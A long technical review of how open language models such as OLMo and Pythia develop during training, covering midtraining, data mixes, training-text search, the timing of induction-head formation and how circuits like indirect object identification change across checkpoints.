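Midtraining can change a model's behaviour a great deal. *How2Everything* (2026) includes scores for OLMo 2 checkpoints on a benchmark of how-to procedures. The 7B model scored 8.39 at step 557,000 and 10.43 at the end of pretraining, about 1.6 trillion tokens later. After midtraining, in which each run used only 50 billion tokens, it scored 22.29.

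During OLMo 2's midtraining, the learning rate falls steadily to zero as the text changes, so the new text may not be the only cause of the higher scores. Lowering the learning rate can raise scores without any change of text. When Groeneveld and colleagues trained the first OLMo 7B for another 1,000 steps on the same corpus while lowering the learning rate to zero, accuracy rose sharply on many tasks. Averaging may also have contributed to the OLMo 2 7B model's scores, because Ai2 ran midtraining three times and averaged the weights. It can't be the whole explanation, though, since the 1B model's score rose from 1.59 to 6.39 without averaging.

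The same problem arises when a researcher tries to date a change inside the model. If a feature for mathematical notation appears just after midtraining begins, the new mathematics text might have produced it, or the lower learning rate might have strengthened a feature that was previously too faint to detect. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to train on the old text while lowering the learning rate in the same way. The step numbers in OLMo 2's checkpoint names also restart at the second stage, so software that sorts checkpoints by step number alone will put midtraining near the beginning.

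The final OLMo 2 models at 7B, 13B and 32B are averages of separate midtraining runs. No training run passed through the averaged weights, so these models do not belong on a training timeline. The last checkpoint of one of the runs is a better endpoint for a developmental study. Ai2 did not average weights for Olmo 3's 7B model, but it did so twice for the 32B model, once before the long-context stage and once at the end.

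For both the 1B and the 7B models of OLMo 2, three midtraining runs start from the same checkpoint and process 50 billion tokens each in different orders, so researchers can compare forked runs without training their own. If a change happens at about the same point in all three, the order of the midtraining text is unlikely to have caused it. Olmo 3 has a fork in which the text itself differs. Its model card lists three checkpoints from experiments that started at 2 trillion tokens and trained on different midtraining mixes, one with more general questions and answers and another with more mathematics, code and reasoning.

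Some post-training checkpoints are public too. According to Ai2's *OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct* model card, Ai2 saved the weights every 20 steps during reinforcement learning.

### The data mix and the data pool

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues published two versions of the text for each stage of base training. The data pool is the cleaned source material, and the data mix is the text that Ai2 drew from it for training. For pretraining, the pool has 9 trillion tokens and the mix about 6 trillion. The midtraining pool has 2 trillion tokens and the long-context extension pool has 640 billion, while the mix for each of these stages has at most 100 billion.

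Anyone counting how often a phrase occurred in training should use the mix, because the pool contains documents that Ai2 never used, and Ai2 repeated some of the documents it judged to be of high quality. If a phrase occurs 900 times in the pool, scaling by 6/9 suggests 600 occurrences in the mix. But the true number is zero if Ai2 dropped every document containing the phrase, and 2,700 if it used each of them three times. Such estimates are especially likely to be wrong for rare phrases, which tend to come from a few documents.

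Even the mix contains data that some models were not trained on. The 32B model, for example, trained on only 5.5 trillion tokens of a 6-trillion-token mix. Researchers can still use the pool to build a different mix and train on it. For those with less computing power, Ai2 also published small samples of the mixes, with 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for midtraining.

### Searching the training text

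Infini-gram, which Michaelov and colleagues used on the Pile, relies on a suffix array, the sorted list of positions described earlier. In this list, all the positions where a given phrase starts are next to each other. The program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. The number of entries from the first to the last is the phrase's count. For a corpus of 3 trillion tokens, finding each end takes about 42 halvings, because 2 to the power of 42 is about 4.4 trillion.

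The count is the number of times that exact sequence of tokens occurs. "Vera Lund" and "Lund, Vera" are different sequences, and an extra space can change the tokens. A sentence in the footer of 10,000 web pages counts 10,000 times unless the developers removed the duplicates. As with the Pile, the count covers the whole corpus, not just the text the model trained on before a given checkpoint.

Groeneveld and colleagues list What's In My Big Data among OLMo's tools. For questions about the whole corpus, such as how many documents are duplicates, it splits the text among many processors and adds up their counts. For searches, it uses an index from words to the documents that contain them, so a researcher can find documents that mention both "Vera Lund" and "Oslo", however far apart. The search counts each matching document once, no matter how often the names appear in it. Researchers who study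 how often a fact occurs usually want this count, because the two parts of a fact seldom appear side by side in a fixed phrase.

OLMoTrace uses an infini-gram index to find long stretches of a model's response that occur word for word in the training text, and shows the user the documents that contain them. Ettinger and colleagues note that with Olmo 3, people can trace a model's written reasoning back to training text in this way.

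A match shows only that the text was available to learn from, not that the document influenced the response. The model may have learned the wording from other pages or composed it from common phrases. A document can also influence a response without matching it, as when a model learns a fact from a French page and states it in English. To show influence, a researcher has to train without the document and see what changes, or estimate the document's effect with a method like the one Lesci and colleagues used on Pythia.

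### The twin run

Ai2 trained two of its first 7B models on different processors to check that its code worked on both. One run used AMD processors on the LUMI supercomputer, and the other used NVIDIA processors on a MosaicML cluster. Both runs used the text in the same order, but their batch sizes differed slightly to suit the machines. Groeneveld and colleagues report "nearly identical performance" on their benchmarks after 2 trillion tokens.

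This is good evidence that the hardware did not noticeably affect the models' abilities. As with Pythia's v0 and v1, equal scores are much weaker evidence that the same heads formed at the same time. Ai2 released checkpoints every 1,000 steps for both models, so outsiders could compare them head by head. They would have to match checkpoints by tokens, because the same step number corresponds to slightly different amounts of text in each model.

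### How OLMo compares with Pythia

OLMo models perform much better than Pythia models of similar size. On eight benchmarks of common sense and basic knowledge, Groeneveld and colleagues measured averages of 69.3 for OLMo 7B and 63.0 for Pythia 6.9B. For the 1B models, the averages were 60.4 for OLMo and 54.5 for Pythia. Later OLMo generations have improved further. Ai2's model card gives Olmo 3 7B an average of 54.7 on mathematics and 30.7 on code, compared with 41.7 and 10.4 for OLMo 2 7B. This matters because researchers can't study when an ability develops in a model that never acquires it. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) leaves out Pythia models below 410M for that reason.

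Much of the advantage comes from longer training, which also complicates comparisons. At 300 billion tokens, Pythia has finished training and its learning rate has fallen to a tenth of the maximum, while OLMo 7B has completed only 12% of its run, with its learning rate still high. Groeneveld and colleagues caution that an intermediate checkpoint's performance depends on its place in the learning-rate schedule. Matching the two families by token count therefore compares a finished model with an unfinished one, while matching them by fraction of training compares models that have processed very different amounts of text.

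Pythia remains better for comparing sizes. Walsh and colleagues give these settings for OLMo 2:

| | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per step | 4.2 million | 8.4 million | 8.4 million |
| Highest learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0009 | 0.0006 |
| Planned length of the learning-rate schedule | 5 trillion tokens, stopped after about 4 trillion | 5 trillion tokens | 6.5 trillion tokens, stopped after about 6 trillion |
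| Attention heads per layer | 32 | 40 | 40, in groups that share keys and values |

The 1B model uses 2.1 million tokens per step, so step 1,000 corresponds to 2.1 billion tokens at 1B and 8.4 billion at 13B. Plotting results against tokens instead of steps corrects for this, but the highest learning rate is still three times larger at 13B than at 7B. A circuit might therefore form earlier in the 13B model because its updates are larger. In the 32B model, each group of five heads shares one set of keys and values, which determine what a head can match and what it copies. Removing a shared key or value affects all five heads, so head-by-head results from the smaller models do not carry over directly.

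OLMo also offers little for comparing seeds. The OLMo 2 repository lists one pretraining run for each size up to 13B, whereas the smaller Pythia models each have nine extra runs with different seeds. The twin and the 1B rerun repeat a run's data, and the midtraining forks are identical until the last few percent of training. Researchers still need Pythia to test whether an early event would happen again with different starting weights.

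### Other suites with public checkpoints and data

LLM360, another open-model project, released two 7B models: Amber, trained mostly on natural language, and Crystal, trained on a mix with much more code. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* compares them to study the effect of the corpus. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses GPT-2 models that a Stanford group trained on an open web corpus, with five seeds at each of two sizes. Apertus-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, but its checkpoints are about 210 billion tokens apart, according to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, and the first comes long after induction heads normally form. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with public data and a checkpoint from each major stage. Researchers can use these checkpoints to compare stages,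 but there are too few to show when a change happened within a stage.

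## When do induction heads form?

Olsson and colleagues based their claim about induction heads on 34 transformers, each trained once. In every model with at least two layers, induction heads appeared and in-context learning improved sharply during the same period, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The loss curve also had a visible bump in this period, which for the largest models came 1–2% of the way through training. Ordinary one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such change. The models belonged to Anthropic, an AI company, and researchers elsewhere have tested the timing on Pythia and OLMo instead.

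### The two scores and the bump

The in-context learning score compares a model's predictions late in a text with its predictions early on. Olsson and colleagues ran each saved copy of a model on 10,000 examples of 512 tokens and took the average loss at the 50th token minus the average loss at the 500th:

score = L(50) − L(500)

They also write it with the opposite sign, so the same change can appear as a rise or a fall on a graph. The score was below 0.15 before the window and stayed at about 0.4 after it. Since the loss is minus the natural logarithm of a probability, a score of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. A score of 0.15 corresponds to a factor of 1.16.

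The score after the window was nearly the same for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion weights. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of that advantage within the first ten tokens, and the score only measures improvement after position 50. The score can therefore show when a change happened within one model, but it is a poor way to compare models. The choice of positions 50 and 500 was arbitrary, and other choices gave the same pattern.

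The prefix-matching score covers one half of the definition of an induction head: whether the head attends to the right place when a sequence of n random tokens is repeated. If n is 50, an induction head at position 51 should attend to position 2. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give the formula as an average over the second half of the sequence:

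prefix-matching score = (1/n) × Σ a(i, i − n + 1), for i from n + 1 to 2n

Here a(i, j) is the share of the head's attention at position i that goes to position j. A perfect head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014 when n is 50.

Olsson and colleagues used a separate copying score for the other half, whether the head makes that token more likely. The two scores can differ a lot. In their largest model, one head that seems to help with translation scored 0.85 on prefix matching and 0.20 on copying. Most of the dates below are based on attention alone.

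The bump is a brief interruption in the loss curve, which otherwise falls more and more slowly. To see what had changed, Olsson and colleagues compared predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* at the start and end of the window. The models had improved on repeated sequences, such as the name "Dursley", but had got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", which follows two instances of "Mrs Dursley". An induction head would cause both changes. This is a single paragraph, chosen for fun, but the mistake is informative because a general improvement at English would not explain it.

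The window is approximate because Olsson and colleagues saved few copies of the larger models around that time. They saved the twelve small models, which have one to six layers, every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, but saved the six larger models only at step numbers that are powers of two. Most of the larger models have copies at 2.15, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only the copy at 4.3 billion falls inside the window. In the two largest, the number of tokens per step rose after 2.15 billion tokens, so the next copy comes later than 4.3 billion.

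The small models seem to have changed somewhat earlier than the headline range. Aoyama and colleagues cite the 2022 study for a range of 1 to 3 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues mention that the learning rate was still warming up (rising from near zero to its maximum) during part of the small models' window. The warm-up ended at 1.5 billion tokens, inside that window, which slightly weakens their argument that the window doesn't appear to match any scheduled change in the learning rate, the warm-up or the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero). The mismatch is clear for weight decay, which they reduced only at about 5 billion tokens.

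### Moving the change by altering the keys

To test whether induction heads cause the improvement, Olsson and colleagues tried to move the date. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and attends where the two match. Olsson and colleagues built models with "smeared" keys, in which each key is a mixture of the position's own key and the one before it:

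new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. In "Vera Lund", the key at "Lund" can now carry information about "Vera", so a head can find "Lund" without help from an earlier layer. If induction heads drive the improvement in in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should show it and a two-layer model might show it sooner than usual, and both happened.

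Nearly all the models in the original timing evidence saw their training data in the same order, so, as Olsson and colleagues point out, an unusually repetitive stretch of text could have set off the change in all of them at once. But the smeared-key models trained on the same text as the ordinary small models and changed earlier, so the batches in the window when the change usually happens cannot be the whole explanation. How hard the head is to build must also matter. A set of small models trained only on books went through the change too. The order of the text may still affect exactly when the change happens, but we can't measure how much from models that share one order.

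The experiment is less decisive about which mechanism is responsible, because smeared keys make it easier to build any mechanism that relies on the previous token, not only induction heads. Olsson and colleagues think the most compelling alternative is that other combinations of cooperating heads form during the same period of training, especially in large models, which have room for more of them. They checked this in small models by removing heads one at a time, and in those with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. They did not run this test on the six larger models, where the evidence is mostly that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves. These results all concern how loss changes along a text, and don't establish whether the same heads let a model pick up a task from a few examples.

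### One Pythia checkpoint in the window

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* tested when induction heads form in Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B parameters. At each of the 154 checkpoints, the researchers looked for the circuit behind a task, such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They estimated how much each connection between components contributed and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They then gave each head in the circuit an induction score, added up the scores, and rescaled the totals for each model across checkpoints. In most of the models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of training.

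Because of the rescaling, the curves show when each model's induction behaviour grew, but not how strong it was compared with other models. The circuit search also adds uncertainty. The paper notes that circuits from early checkpoints mean little, because the model cannot yet do the task. Part of the apparent rise could therefore come from the search starting to pick out the right heads, rather than from the heads changing.

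The larger limit is the checkpoint grid. In Pythia, the 2022 window runs from step 1,192 to step 2,384, and only one checkpoint falls inside it:

| Step | Tokens | Position relative to the window |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.07 billion | Before |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion | Before |
| 2,000 | 4.19 billion | Inside |
| 3,000 | 6.29 billion | After |

A head that formed at 2.2 billion tokens, before the window, and one that formed at 4.1 billion would both be missing at step 1,000 and present at step 2,000. A head that formed at 4.5 billion, well inside the window, would first appear at step 3,000.

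The Pythia result still tests the claim, because induction heads could have formed at 200 million tokens or at 20 billion, and they didn't. It supports the order of magnitude in a different model family trained on different text. It can't confirm exactly when the window starts or ends, or show how sudden the change was. The agreement between Pythia sizes adds little evidence, because all the sizes were trained on the same data in the same order.

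### How checkpoints and cutoffs move a date

In a June 2026 preprint, Xu gives a later date. Xu tested ten checkpoints of Pythia 1B on 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence contains a random pair A B and, after some filler, A again. A head's selectivity is the attention it gives to B divided by the average attention it gives to other positions. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its selectivity was at least 50, and dated the circuit to the first checkpoint with three such heads. This was step 3,000, or about 6 billion tokens, which is outside the window.

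The later date may reflect the gap between tested checkpoints rather than a difference in the model. Xu tested no checkpoints between step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) and step 3,000 (6.29 billion tokens), so the third head could have crossed the cutoff anywhere in that range, which includes the whole 2022 window.

Another table in the same paper shows that at least one head had passed the selectivity cutoff of 50 by step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, a third of the reported token count. Xu measured attention to randomly chosen positions at five checkpoints, including step 1,000, to find out how high selectivity can go by chance. The strongest real induction head at that step had a selectivity of 125. The table does not give the number of heads above 50, so the reported date for three heads could still be right.

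A lower cutoff gives a different result again. At step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, 20 heads had a selectivity above about 1.5, a level that 99% of the chance measurements fell below. At step 5,000 there were 33, the same number as at the end of training. By this standard, more than half of the growth was over by step 1,000. But attention one and a half times the average is weak, and most of these heads may do little copying.

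The choice of quantity matters as well. Xu also tracked how varied each head's output is across the 2,000 sequences. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the independent directions in that output (its singular values), the measure is

PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σ σⱼ²

which is roughly the number of directions that the head uses. For the head that ends up as the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, PR jumped from 2.6 at 0.13 billion tokens to 27 at 0.54 billion. Its selectivity was still only 3.9 at 1.07 billion tokens and had reached 172 at 6.29 billion. Someone who used PR would date this head more than ten times earlier than someone who used selectivity on the same ten checkpoints. However, PR also rises in heads that go on to do other jobs, so an early rise shows that a head is becoming active, not what it will do.

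Xu's figures for the first heads conflict. In the paper's text, the first head in Pythia 1B passes the cutoff at about 6 billion tokens, but in a table of how early the final circuit becomes visible, one of the circuit's three heads passes at 0.5 billion. Rerunning the test on every checkpoint from step 256 to step 3,000 would take five evaluations of a small model, and would resolve this conflict and show when the first heads form.

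### OLMo, OLMoE and attention sinks

Using the three-head criterion, Xu dates the induction circuit to 23 billion tokens in OLMo 1B (the July 2024 version) and to no later than 20 billion in OLMoE, whose first public checkpoint is at that point. OLMo 1B's final circuit has only three heads above the cutoff. Two of them had already passed it at 10 billion tokens, so the 23-billion date depends on the third. If Xu had required five heads, OLMo 1B would have no date.

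These dates are not good evidence that OLMo models develop more slowly than Pythia. Xu first presents the comparison between Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B as one that isolates the corpus, but later acknowledges that the architecture differs too. OLMo 1B has twice as many heads, 256 compared with 128. According to Xu, both OLMo 1B and OLMoE trained on DCLM, a corpus of web pages. Ai2 lists different pretraining mixes for the two releases, so that claim needs checking against the model cards.

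Xu also measured when attention sinks form. These are heads that send much of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever that token is, and they have little effect on most inputs. Some researchers had treated sinks and induction heads as parts of one general change in attention early in training. The table shows the share of all heads that Xu classed as sinks.

| Tokens | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
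|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 billion | 10.9% | not tested | no checkpoint |
| 20–23 billion | 29.7% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| About 80 billion | 46.1% | not tested | not tested |
| 104–117 billion | not tested | 7.4% | 42.2% |
| 264 billion | past the end | 70.3% | not tested |
| 300 billion (Pythia), 419 billion (OLMoE) | 57.8% | not tested | 50.8% |
| End of training (OLMo and OLMoE) | past the end | 80.9% | 75.8% |

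In OLMo 1B, attention sinks came to make up more than half of all heads at 264 billion tokens, about 11 times the token count at which induction heads formed. In OLMoE, the ratio was 21. Xu concludes that sinks and induction heads form in separate transitions, at least in these two models. None of the three models had sinks in its first two layers at any checkpoint.

The size of the gap depends on the comparison, which sets three induction heads against sinks in half of the model. If one asks instead when the first head of each kind appeared, the gap disappears. Xu reports the first sink at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B, 10 billion in OLMo 1B and 20 billion in OLMoE, and in each model the first induction heads appear at the same checkpoint. The OLMo sink is doubtful, since the model's counts are back at zero at 23 and 52 billion tokens. A more cautious conclusion is that sinks went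 on spreading through all three models long after the number of induction heads had levelled off. (The number levels off, but the heads that make it up keep changing.)

Xu describes the rise in OLMo 1B, from 7% to 70%, as a sharp phase transition. But the checkpoints on either side of it are 70,000 steps apart, and between them the model trained on half as much text as Pythia does in its whole training run. According to Aoyama and colleagues, OLMo models have a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. If that holds for this model, there are about 69 untested checkpoints in the gap. Testing them would show whether the rise is sharp or only looks sharp because the tested checkpoints are so far apart.

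### Retraining on a finer grid

Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so a closer look requires new training. Retraining a small Pythia model and saving it every 100 steps would give twelve checkpoints in the window instead of one. These would show when induction heads form in the new run rather than the published one, because retraining does not reproduce the published weights exactly. The heads might well form at about the same time in both runs, but the published checkpoints are too far apart to check this closely.

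Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, studied both the public Pythia checkpoints and a small language model that they trained from scratch. They looked at influence, meaning how much extra training on one token would change the loss on another, rather than at attention. Their method samples many weight settings close to a checkpoint, favouring those with low loss, and records the loss on every token under each setting. The influence of token i on token j is then

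influence = −Cov(loss on i, loss on j)

The covariance is positive if the two losses tend to rise and fall together. In that case, weights that suit one token also suit the other, so more training on i should lower the loss on j, which corresponds to a negative influence.

To study induction, Lee and colleagues averaged the influence among tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the same text. In the Pythia models, this average reached a turning point at about step 128, or 0.27 billion tokens, then grew stronger until about step 30,000 and weakened afterwards. Lee and colleagues think this matches the dates in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. The start dates match poorly, because that paper's 2 billion tokens corresponds to about step 950, more than seven times later than step 128. Tokens in repeated pairs may begin to affect one another before any head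 is good at induction, perhaps because the model is learning which words commonly occur together.

The peak is also hard to square with the theory behind the method. Suppose training is moving from one kind of solution, U, to another, V, and the probability of being in U is p. The change of solution then adds

p(1 − p) × (difference in loss on i between U and V) × (difference in loss on j between U and V)

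to the covariance. The term is largest when p is one half, so influence should be strongest in the middle of a transition. Lee and colleagues derive this as something that may happen under some conditions, and they found such peaks in a toy model. In Pythia, however, the peak comes at about 63 billion tokens, long after the induction heads have formed. Whatever changes at that point, the peak doesn't date the heads.

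The results were clearer in the small model trained from scratch, where influence among induction patterns rose sharply while the circuit was forming. Lee and colleagues then gave induction patterns extra weight at different times in training. Extra weight just as the circuit began to form sped up the heads' development much more than the same extra weight earlier. Repetition in the training text therefore seems to matter most at a particular stage. Observing the public checkpoints alone could not have established this.

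### What sets the date

All these dates can be given in tokens or in steps. Induction heads might need a certain amount of text to form, however many updates it is divided into, or a certain number of updates, however much text each one uses. The current Pythia models cannot separate these two possibilities, because every step uses the same number of tokens at every size. For example, heads that form after 2 billion tokens form after about 950 steps in every model. Agreement across the eight sizes therefore supports both possibilities equally.

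Aoyama and colleagues separated the two by training their own models. Most were small GPT-2 models with two layers and 50 million weights, and others had 125 or 350 million. Each trained on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size B (the number of sequences per step) from 4 to 512, and the context length C (the number of tokens per sequence) from 4 to 2,048. For each run they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head, fitted three straight lines to the curve, and dated formation to the point where the flat first line met the steep second one. This date marks the start of the rise, so it is earlier than any date based on a high cutoff.

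Across 35 models, including six from Pythia, they fitted the number of steps U and the number of tokens N at that point:

U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

N = U × B × C = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

with T = e^13.26, or about 574,000. If only the amount of text mattered, both exponents in the first equation would be 1, and N would be the same for every model. If only the number of updates mattered, both would be 0. The fitted values lie in between, so neither tokens nor steps is the right clock by itself. Doubling the batch size makes the heads appear after 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens. Doubling the context length means 35% fewer steps and 30% more tokens.

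Model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads form. When Aoyama and colleagues added it to the equation, its exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.13. That interval is still consistent with a modest effect, in which a model a hundred times larger forms its heads earlier or later by a factor of up to 1.8.

Pythia uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, so B^0.37 is about 13.0 and C^0.62 is about 113. The equation then gives

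U = 574,000 / (13.0 × 113) ≈ 390 steps

N ≈ 390 × 2,097,152 ≈ 0.82 billion tokens

With less rounding in the exponents, the result is nearer 410 steps. Either result places the start of the rise between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. This isn't an independent prediction for Pythia, because the six Pythia models were used to fit the equation. They also add less information to the fit than six models normally would, because they all have the same batch size and context length.

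EleutherAI's older v0 models have too few early checkpoints to test the equation. Three of them used twice as many tokens per step as the others. If that came from doubling the number of sequences, the equation puts the start of the rise at about 1.3 billion tokens for those three and 0.8 billion for the others. The first v0 checkpoint after the start of training comes at 2.1 billion tokens, when the rise should already have begun in both groups.

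The dates for Pythia models can now be set side by side.

| What the date marks | Step | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Influence among repeated pairs turns | About 128 | 0.27 billion |
| Best prefix-matching score starts to rise (from the equation) | About 390 | 0.82 billion |
| Summed induction score of circuit heads rises | Soon after 950 | Soon after 2 billion |
| Strongest head in Pythia 1B has a selectivity above 50 | By 1,000 | By 2.1 billion |
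| Three heads in Pythia 1B have a selectivity above 50 | Between 512 and 3,000 | Between 1.07 and 6.3 billion |

The attention-based dates in the last four rows fit a single gradual process in which some head starts to improve at about 0.8 billion tokens, at least one is strong by 2.1 billion, and several are by 6.3 billion. Much of the apparent disagreement in the literature is about what counts as "formed".

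The gap between measures can depend on the training set-up. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the equation to the moment when a model's accuracy at completing repeated pairs starts to rise. At Pythia's settings, their two fits give about 410 steps for attention and 450 for accuracy. For a batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, they give about 2,900 and 9,200. A researcher could therefore find a long delay between the head and the behaviour in a model trained with small batches, but miss it in Pythia.

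The equation appears to fit very well, but the correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed tokens overstates how well. The observed number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by B × C, and the prediction also rises with B and C, so the two would correlate fairly well even if the equation predicted the steps badly. In a harder test, which fitted the equation on 80% of the models and predicted the number of steps for the rest, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation. That is still impressive for a formula with three fitted numbers. Repeating six of the set-ups with two more seeds made very little difference to when the heads formed.

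The equation is less accurate outside the range it was fitted on. The models in the 2022 study used a context of 8,192 tokens and about 128 sequences per step, so the equation predicts that the rise starts at about 0.37 billion tokens. The small models in that study changed between 1 and 3 billion tokens. Some of the difference must arise because the equation dates only the start of the rise, while the observed range covers all of it. The learning rate, which the equation leaves out, may be another reason. In the 2022 models it was still warming up until 1.5 billion tokens, so the early updates were smaller. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would take little compute with models of this size.

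For OLMo 1B, which uses about as many tokens per step as Pythia, the equation predicts that the rise starts before 1 billion tokens at any usual context length. If that is right, the first public checkpoint, at 2 billion tokens, is too late to show the start, and the date of 23 billion tokens marks a late stage of the rise.

### Repetition in the training text

Batch size and context length affect how soon induction heads form, but heads form only if the text contains enough repeated pairs of tokens. Longer contexts contain more of these pairs, so Aoyama and colleagues also varied repetition separately. They cut natural text into chunks of equal length and selected them so that between 30% and 100% contained a repeated pair. At 30%, no induction heads formed. From 40% upwards, more repetition gave a steeper rise and a higher final score but did not significantly change when the rise began.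 The evidence that repetition doesn't affect the start is fairly weak, because it comes from seven runs in which more repetition went with an earlier start (a rank correlation of −0.64), and seven runs are too few to rule out a real effect.

In a second experiment, they measured repetition in two ways. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. If each word is a token, two of the ten tokens in "Vera Lund met Ole Berg before Vera Lund left town" have occurred before, so the frequency is 0.2. The second "Vera" is followed by "Lund" again, but the second "Lund" is followed by "left" instead of "met", so the reliability is 0.5.

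Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text that had the word-pair statistics of real English but set values of these two quantities. Heads formed above a fairly clear boundary:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

Induction heads can form at a reliability of about 0.20 if half of the tokens are repeats, but they need about 0.37 if only a tenth are. Their formation was more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to the frequency of repeats, and none formed at a reliability of 0.1, however common the repeats were. This makes sense because induction heads copy what came next last time, which is only useful if the same token is likely to come next again.

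Repetition alone was not enough. In fully synthetic text where each token was independent of the one before, no head learned the attention pattern even when frequency and reliability were both set to 0.9, although other measures showed partial signs of induction. Near the boundary, heads were more likely to form if a few words were very common and most were rare, as in natural language, and if words fell into categories whose members behave alike.

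In a comment published with the 2022 study, Tom Lieberum reported that models easily learn induction on synthetic data with a context of 4 tokens. He suspected that the minimum context length depends on how useful induction is for the particular data. Later experiments support him. Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads in models trained on natural text with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. More than 95% of natural chunks of up to 16 tokens contain no repeated pair, whereas synthetic data can have one in every chunk.

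Beyond some length, a longer context may delay induction heads, because they have to find the right token among more tokens. A 2025 study by Zucchet and colleagues found that this delayed learning on an artificial recall task. Aoyama and colleagues saw a possible sign of the same reversal in ordinary language modelling, with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens and 128 sequences per step, but they do not know whether it is systematic. If it is, their equation will predict that the heads form earlier than they actually do in models trained with very long contexts.

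## Do the same heads keep doing the work?

Researchers usually work out a circuit in a finished model. If the circuit stayed the same throughout training, an analysis of the last checkpoint would apply to all the others, and probably to the same model after further training. The dates in the previous section don't show whether the circuit stays the same. Induction heads form in Pythia within the first few billion tokens, but the heads that perform induction at 6 billion tokens may not be the ones that perform it at 300 billion.

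### The John and Mary circuit

The usual test case is indirect object identification, as in the previous section's example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", which occurs once, rather than "John", which occurs twice. Researchers measure the logit difference, which is the raw score for "Mary" minus the raw score for "John". A difference of 1 means the model gives "Mary" about 2.7 times as much probability as "John", and a negative difference means it gives "John" the higher probability.

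Wang and colleagues worked out the circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small in 2023. It has three steps:

1. At the second "John", induction heads and duplicate-token heads (which attend from a word to its earlier occurrence) register that the name has come up before.
2. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads pick up this information and steer later heads away from "John", the subject.
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of a name that the model already expects.

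Pythia's circuit differs from GPT-2's in some details. Pythia's copy-suppression heads help by making the wrong name less likely, whereas GPT-2's make the correct name less likely. Pythia-160M, the smallest Pythia model that learns the task, does it without duplicate-token heads.

### Searching for circuits at every checkpoint

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* follows four tasks through training. Each prompt is paired with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer.

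| Task | Prompt | Right answer | Corrupted version | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "…John gave a drink to" | "Mary", not "John" | "…Mary gave a drink to" | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he", not "she" | A name of the other gender | 70 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | A number above 32 | A first year ending in 01 | 200 |
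| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", not "is" | "The key on the cabinet" | 200 |

To test whether a connection between two components matters, one can run the model on the normal prompt but replace the value passing along that connection with the one from the corrupted prompt. If the model does worse, the connection matters. Testing every connection this way at 154 checkpoints would take far too long, so the researchers used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates the effects of all the swaps at once from how steeply the loss changes as each activation changes. They ranked the connections by estimated effect and kept the smallest set that still met the 80% requirement from the previous section when they corrupted all the others.

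A set that passes the 80% rule accounts for most of the model's performance on the task, but it can leave out components that help. Components near the cutoff can also enter or leave the set between checkpoints because their estimated effects changed slightly. Some of the change in circuit membership is therefore probably noise.

### Heads that change jobs

The clearest changes are in Pythia-160M. Head 6 in layer 4, written (4,6) with both numbers counted from zero, became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens. It suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, near step 14,300, a tenth of the way through training. The greater-than circuit relies on successor heads, which make the model more likely to predict the next item in a series, such as "12" after "11". The main successor head, (5,9), lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as (11,0) gained it.

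The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed. The researchers think it plausible that other components make up for a head that stops working, but they don't identify the mechanism.

The change may look sudden partly because of how the score is calculated. To test whether a head copies names, the researchers passed each name through the head's output weights and checked whether it came out among the five highest-scoring tokens. If many names slip from fifth place to sixth, the score falls sharply even though the head has barely changed. The rank of each name would show whether (4,6) really changed abruptly. Either way, an account of the finished model that names particular heads does not hold for earlier checkpoints, though an account of the roles that heads play might.

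### Does a stable score mean a stable algorithm?

To test the roles, the researchers used path patching, which changes one head's output and lets the change reach the prediction only through chosen later components. They gave each step a score:

score = effect of the heads identified for the step / effect of all heads that could act at that point

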